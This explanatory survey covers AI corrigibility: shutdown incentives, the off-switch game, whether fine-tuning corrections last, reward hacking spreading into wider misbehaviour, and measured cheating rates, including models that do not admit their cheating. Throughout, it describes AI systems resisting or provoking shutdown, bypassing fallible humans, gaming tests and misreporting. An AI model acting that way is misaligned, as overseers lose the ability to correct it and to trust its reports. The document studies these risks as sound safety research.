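Developers can also put a new specification in the model's instructions, without further training. The effect is immediate but hard to predict. *Continuous Process-Level Evaluation for Evolving Enterprise AI Agent Skills* (2026) compared two versions of the instructions for a task that involved apportioning revenue. With the model GPT-5.6 Sol, results for the two versions differed by 1.2 percentage points in the coding program Claude Code and by 12.9 points in another, Codex. With the model Sonnet 4.6, the differences were 6.3 and 0.4 points respectively. A company that revises its instructions therefore has to test them again with each model and each program.

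### The corrigibility problem

If a model misbehaves today, its developers can normally stop it and retrain it. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) asked what would happen if a system were capable enough to interfere with this. They call a system corrigible if it lets its operators correct it or shut it down without resistance. It must also not deceive or manipulate them, and any new system it builds must be correctable too. If its safety measures break, it should repair them or at least tell the operators.

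An agent that maximises a fixed objective is not corrigible by default. Suppose an advanced agent maximises watch time, and its engineers want it to maximise user satisfaction instead. The change would reduce future watch time, so the agent would score higher by preventing it. This is true even if the agent has no instinct for self-preservation and knows exactly what its engineers meant to ask for.

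Soares and colleagues studied a simple case in which the only way to correct an agent is to press a shutdown button. They wanted an objective that makes the agent shut down when someone presses the button, gives it no reason to cause or prevent the press, and ensures that any successors it builds also obey the button. Otherwise the agent should do its normal job.

The obvious solution is to give the agent one payoff for working and another for shutting down when told to. Suppose working is worth 10 and the engineers will press the shutdown button with probability 0.5. The agent can trick them into changing that probability to 0.1 or 0.9, but doing so reduces the value of its work from 10 to 9. The table shows the agent's expected payoff.

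| Payoff for shutting down | Leave the engineers alone | Trick them out of pressing | Trick them into pressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |

If being shut down gives the agent a lower score than continuing to work, it gains by preventing shutdown, and if the score is higher, it gains by provoking shutdown, perhaps by doing something harmful on purpose. The agent does best to leave the engineers alone only when the two scores are equal. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) had already explored making an AI indifferent to the outcome. But an indifferent agent has no reason to keep the shutdown button working. If a wire comes loose and fixing it takes any effort away from the job, the repair lowers the agent's score.

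Soares and colleagues also doubted that penalties for deception would help, because the agent would still gain from misleading its engineers in any way the penalty did not define as deception. They thought it unwise to build a system with a reason to resist and then try to block each method of resistance. In 2015 they knew of no objective that met all their requirements.

### The off-switch game

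*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposes making the agent uncertain about its goal. The agent tries to do what is best for a person but does not know exactly what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait, which gives the person a chance to switch it off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The person knows which it is and the agent does not.

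| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to the person | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 | 6 |

The agent does best by deferring to the person, who allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. The agent leaves its off switch alone because the person's decision is useful information about what the agent is trying to achieve.

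People make mistakes, however. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, deferring is worth:

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*

When *e* is 0.4, this equals the 2 the agent would get by acting at once. If the person is wrong more often than that, the agent does better by bypassing them.

The same calculation works for other levels of confidence. If the agent thinks the action is good with probability *p*, and *p* is at least a half, acting is worth 20*p* − 10 and deferring is worth 10*p* − 10*e*. Deferring is therefore better only if *e* is less than 1 − *p*, that is, if the person is less likely to be wrong than the agent. An agent that is 90 per cent sure should defer only to someone who errs less than 10 per cent of the time, and one that is 99 per cent sure only to someone who errs less than 1 per cent of the time. An agent that is certain the action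 is good expects 10 whether it acts or defers to a perfect judge, and expects less if it defers to anyone who ever errs.

Sometimes an agent should not let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. They also warn against making an agent as uncertain as possible about what the person wants, because it could not then choose a useful action to propose. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) supports their main point with a different model. In that model, if the person's judgement is imperfect, the agent leaves the switch working only if it is uncertain about what the person wants.

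### Where uncertainty is not enough

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that programming errors can remove an agent's incentive to obey. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the theory behind the off-switch game.) Suppose that programmers mistakenly tell the agent in the example that the action is good with a probability of 0.99 instead of 0.6, and that the person errs 5 per cent of the time. Deferring is actually worth 5.5 and acting is worth 2, but the agent calculates 9.4 for deferring and 9.8 for acting, so it bypasses the person. The error therefore disables the off switch in the situation where operators need it most, when the programmers have made a mistake.

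Designers can also give an agent a mistaken goal and leave it uncertain only about the means. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that must maximise people's inner satisfaction but has to learn what satisfies them. It might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge another limit. In their game, the agent can learn about the goal only from the person at the switch. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

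The game also does not describe today's language models. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that an agent is uncertain about its goal, in the sense the theory needs, only if its designers made the goal an unknown quantity for it to estimate. Current training instead rewards models according to fixed proxies. A model may be able to explain that its developers could have chosen the wrong reward, but that possibility may not affect its decisions. We therefore cannot determine from theory how easily developers can correct current models, and the best evidence comes from retraining them.

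### How well retraining lasts

Developers mostly correct a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further to change its behaviour. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, found that fine-tuned models easily drift back towards their earlier behaviour, and called this property elasticity.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned three Llama models on three datasets and saved each model at three points during training. They then trained later versions on the answers of earlier ones, and earlier versions on the answers of later ones. The training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training text, was lower when training back towards an earlier version in all 27 comparisons. For the smallest model and a general instruction dataset, the loss was 0.159 going one step back and 0.202 going one step forward. Some differences were tiny, such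 as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The loss also depends on how predictable the answers are, so it is only an indirect measure of how hard a model is to change.

Their other main experiment comes closer to testing whether a correction wears off. They fine-tuned two models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of good behaviour, such as safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more good examples started out better but deteriorated faster, before levelling off. The initial fall was also faster in larger models and in models trained on more text in pre-training, the first and longest stage of training.

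Ji and colleagues explain this with a comparison to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further. Pre-training is the stiffer spring because it uses far more text than fine-tuning. In their theory, if pre-training used 1,000 times as much text, a small amount of new training would disturb what the model learned in fine-tuning roughly 1,000 times as much as what it learned in pre-training. The models they tested had at most 13 billion parameters, and they did not follow any model through all its stages of training. Even so, a company that corrects a fault and later fine-tunes the model for something else should check that the fault has not returned.

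A small set of training data can outweigh a much larger one. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained models to assign ships to trade routes in a fictional world. Between pre-training and fine-tuning, they gave a model 190 million tokens (words or parts of words) of documents about dispatchers who follow a fair charter even when it costs more. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the fair choice was also the most profitable. In new cases where the fair choice was not the most profitable, the model chose fairly 90 per cent of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, with ones that put profit first, that figure fell to 13 per cent.

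The two versions of the model still endorsed the charter about equally in conversation. A developer who checked the model by asking about its principles would have missed the change. The result also means that developers may be able to fix a fault in a model with a few well-chosen examples, but that the fault may return after a few bad ones.

Describing a rule in documents was much less reliable than demonstrating it. Baines and colleagues left two of the charter's seven clauses out of the fine-tuning examples. The model followed those two clauses 53 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for a model trained without any documents about the charter. In a smaller model, the documents raised the figure only from 26 to 37 per cent. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a similar weakness. Researchers trained one model on 230,000 documents about AI systems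 behaving well and another on the same number about them behaving badly. The models differed on multiple-choice questions that resembled the documents, but after further training in reasoning they behaved much the same in realistic tasks.

Repeating one stage of a model's training with better examples can also leave part of a fault in place. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examines models that summarise a source less faithfully when it conflicts with what they have learned. After the researchers reran one stage with corrected examples, the model faithfully summarised 97.4 per cent of sources that agreed with what it had learned and 86.7 per cent of those that conflicted with it, a gap of 10.7 points. The gap for the ordinary version was 22 to 26 points, depending on whether it reasoned in writing first, so the retraining probably reduced the fault without removing it.

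The best evidence that good behaviour can last comes from *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, also at OpenAI, added to a model's ordinary training a small share of conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty and openness to correction. The model then did better than a comparable one on 44 of 53 benchmarks, including tests of deception and cheating. Behaviour improved in other areas even when the added conversations were only about health.

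Jagadeesh and colleagues also fine-tuned the improved model on bad medical advice, and it deteriorated less than a model that had not been through this stage of training at all. Because of that comparison, ordinary training may explain some of the difference. A model that resists harmful changes might also resist necessary corrections. Their model still responded normally to prompts asking for helpful behaviour, which is reassuring, but they did not test whether developers could later remove a trait they came to regard as a mistake.

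All of these results can occur without a model resisting on purpose, although in some experiments models have acted to preserve their existing values during training.

### How learning to cheat can spread

Reward hacking is an instance of Goodhart's law in which a model in training finds an unintended way to earn a high reward. Anthropic describes an older example from a boat-racing game, in which an AI scored best by circling the checkpoints forever instead of finishing the race. If a model learns only that trick, developers can close the loophole and retrain it, but their job is harder if learning the trick also changes how the model behaves elsewhere.

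Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found that a model that learns to cheat on coding problems can also start to misbehave in other ways, independently replicating a result that Anthropic researchers reported in November 2025. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong, so it could pass only by cheating, for example by ending the program before the tests ran. They then combined ten measures of wider misbehaviour, such as deceiving users or sabotaging oversight, into a single score. Models that learned to cheat became clearly worse on this score, while models trained on a version of the problems without loopholes did not.

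The researchers tested two remedies. The first was inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this case. The second was training the model beforehand on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws.

| Training | Did the model cheat? | Wider misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty tests only | Yes | 0.25 to 0.36 |
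| Faulty tests with inoculation prompting | Yes | About the same as in models that never learned to cheat |
| Documents first, then faulty tests | Yes | 0.37 to 0.55 |

Inoculation prompting worked even though it did nothing to stop the cheating, probably because a model with permission to cheat is following instructions, so training does not teach it to break rules in general. After reading the documents, the model spoke favourably of reward hacking and defended that view in debate, yet its behaviour deteriorated more than that of a model that had not read them. As with the shipping charter, changing what a model said about a subject did not reliably change what it did.

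In some settings, inoculation prompting also reduces the cheating itself. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) fine-tuned a smaller model entirely on examples of cheating. With two of the four prompts tested, the model solved more problems correctly after training than before. Instructions unrelated to cheating worked much worse, so the benefit depended on what the instruction said.

The evidence is mixed. Jose and Stastny used one model and one set of tasks, and they cite another replication, by Satvik Golechha and colleagues, that found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting. Learning to cheat also does not always lead to other visible misbehaviour. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on reward hacking gave no misaligned answers on the main test. But a pattern of internal activity that the researchers associate with toxic behaviour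 became stronger, which they suggest could serve as an early warning.

### How often current models cheat

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its tests of five models' hacking skills, where a model has to find a hidden code without breaking certain rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tried to cheat at least some of the time. A Chinese news report by 茄子 (2026), *最新安全评估报告*, gives rates from 7.8 per cent of attempts for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less, and AISI concludes that training methods matter a great deal.

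The security company Gray Swan found much larger differences when it gave AI agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. The table combines figures from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* with figures reported in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
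| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

These rates are not comparable with AISI's because the tasks were different. But the spread suggests that training models with rewards does not have to make them cheat. The rates for Google's models alone differ by a factor of almost eight, though those models differ in more than how Google trained them to behave.

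A low rate of cheating may not hold on harder tasks. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found that models that almost never cheated on standard tasks did so more often on harder versions, where honest solutions were more difficult to find. Simple changes that closed loopholes in the test environment cut cheating by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7 per cent, which implies a fall from about 6.5 per cent to 0.8 per cent. They did not reduce success at the tasks. However, these changes corrected the tasks without altering the models' dispositions.

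Developers cannot rely on a model to report its own cheating. When AISI asked models about their cheating, they did not consistently admit it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention it. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, by contrast, 72 per cent of cheating episodes included an explicit rationale. Checking a model's reasoning is therefore useful in some settings, but reasoning that does not mention cheating is weak evidence that the model followed the rules.

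### Objectives that stay open to revision

Goal uncertainty can also change how an agent interprets the reward its designers wrote. In 2017 Hadfield-Menell and co-authors proposed "inverse reward design", in which the agent treats the stated reward as evidence of what the designers meant, rather than as the goal itself. It asks how likely they would have been to write that reward if they had wanted something else:

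probability of a goal, given the stated reward ∝ probability of writing that reward, given the goal × prior probability of the goal

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The agent estimates how likely the designers were to write the reward based on the situations they had in mind when they wrote it.

Suppose designers reward a delivery robot for speed and test it only in paved yards. The robot is then used in a garden, where crossing a flower bed would save time worth 10. Taken literally, the reward favours the short cut. But the designers would have written the same reward whether or not they cared about flowers, because their test yards had none. The reward therefore gives the robot no evidence about whether flower beds matter, and it must rely on its prior belief. If it assigns a 50% chance to trampling the bed doing damage worth 100, the expected damage is 50, and crossing has an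 expected net loss of 40.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Cross the flower bed | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (10 − 100) | −40 |
| Go round it | 0 | 0 |
| Ask the owner, then decide | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 | 5 |

Asking is best as long as the penalty for asking is less than 5. But a robot that asked about every unfamiliar object would be of little use, so it needs a sensible idea of which omissions matter. Carey's objection applies here too, because a robot whose designers never allowed for the possibility that flowers have value would cross the flower bed without asking.

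Language models do not do this calculation, but inoculation prompting relies on a similar idea. A reward for cheating normally suggests that the developers want a model that cheats, and the prompt gives a more innocent explanation for the reward. Training a model to be open to correction, as Jagadeesh and colleagues did, is another practical substitute. It makes the model inclined to accept changes without giving it a reason to, so developers have to keep testing whether that inclination survives later training.

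In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose AI systems whose only final goal is to be shut down. People would get useful work from such a system by offering shutdown as the reward. If it became capable enough to escape its constraints, it would use that ability to shut itself down, which would also alert its developers. The danger, as in the corrigibility example, is that a high payoff for shutdown gives the system a reason to provoke people into shutting it down. Goldstein and Robinson argue that developers can overcome this, but the plan still depends on training the intended goal into the system, and the experiments on retraining suggest it is hard to verify that this has worked.

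Developers can also keep earlier versions of a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, and restore one if an update goes wrong. They can do this without understanding the model's aims, but it helps only if somebody notices the fault while an acceptable older version still exists. If every version has the same fault, developers have to retrain the model and test how it behaves in situations that the new training did not cover.
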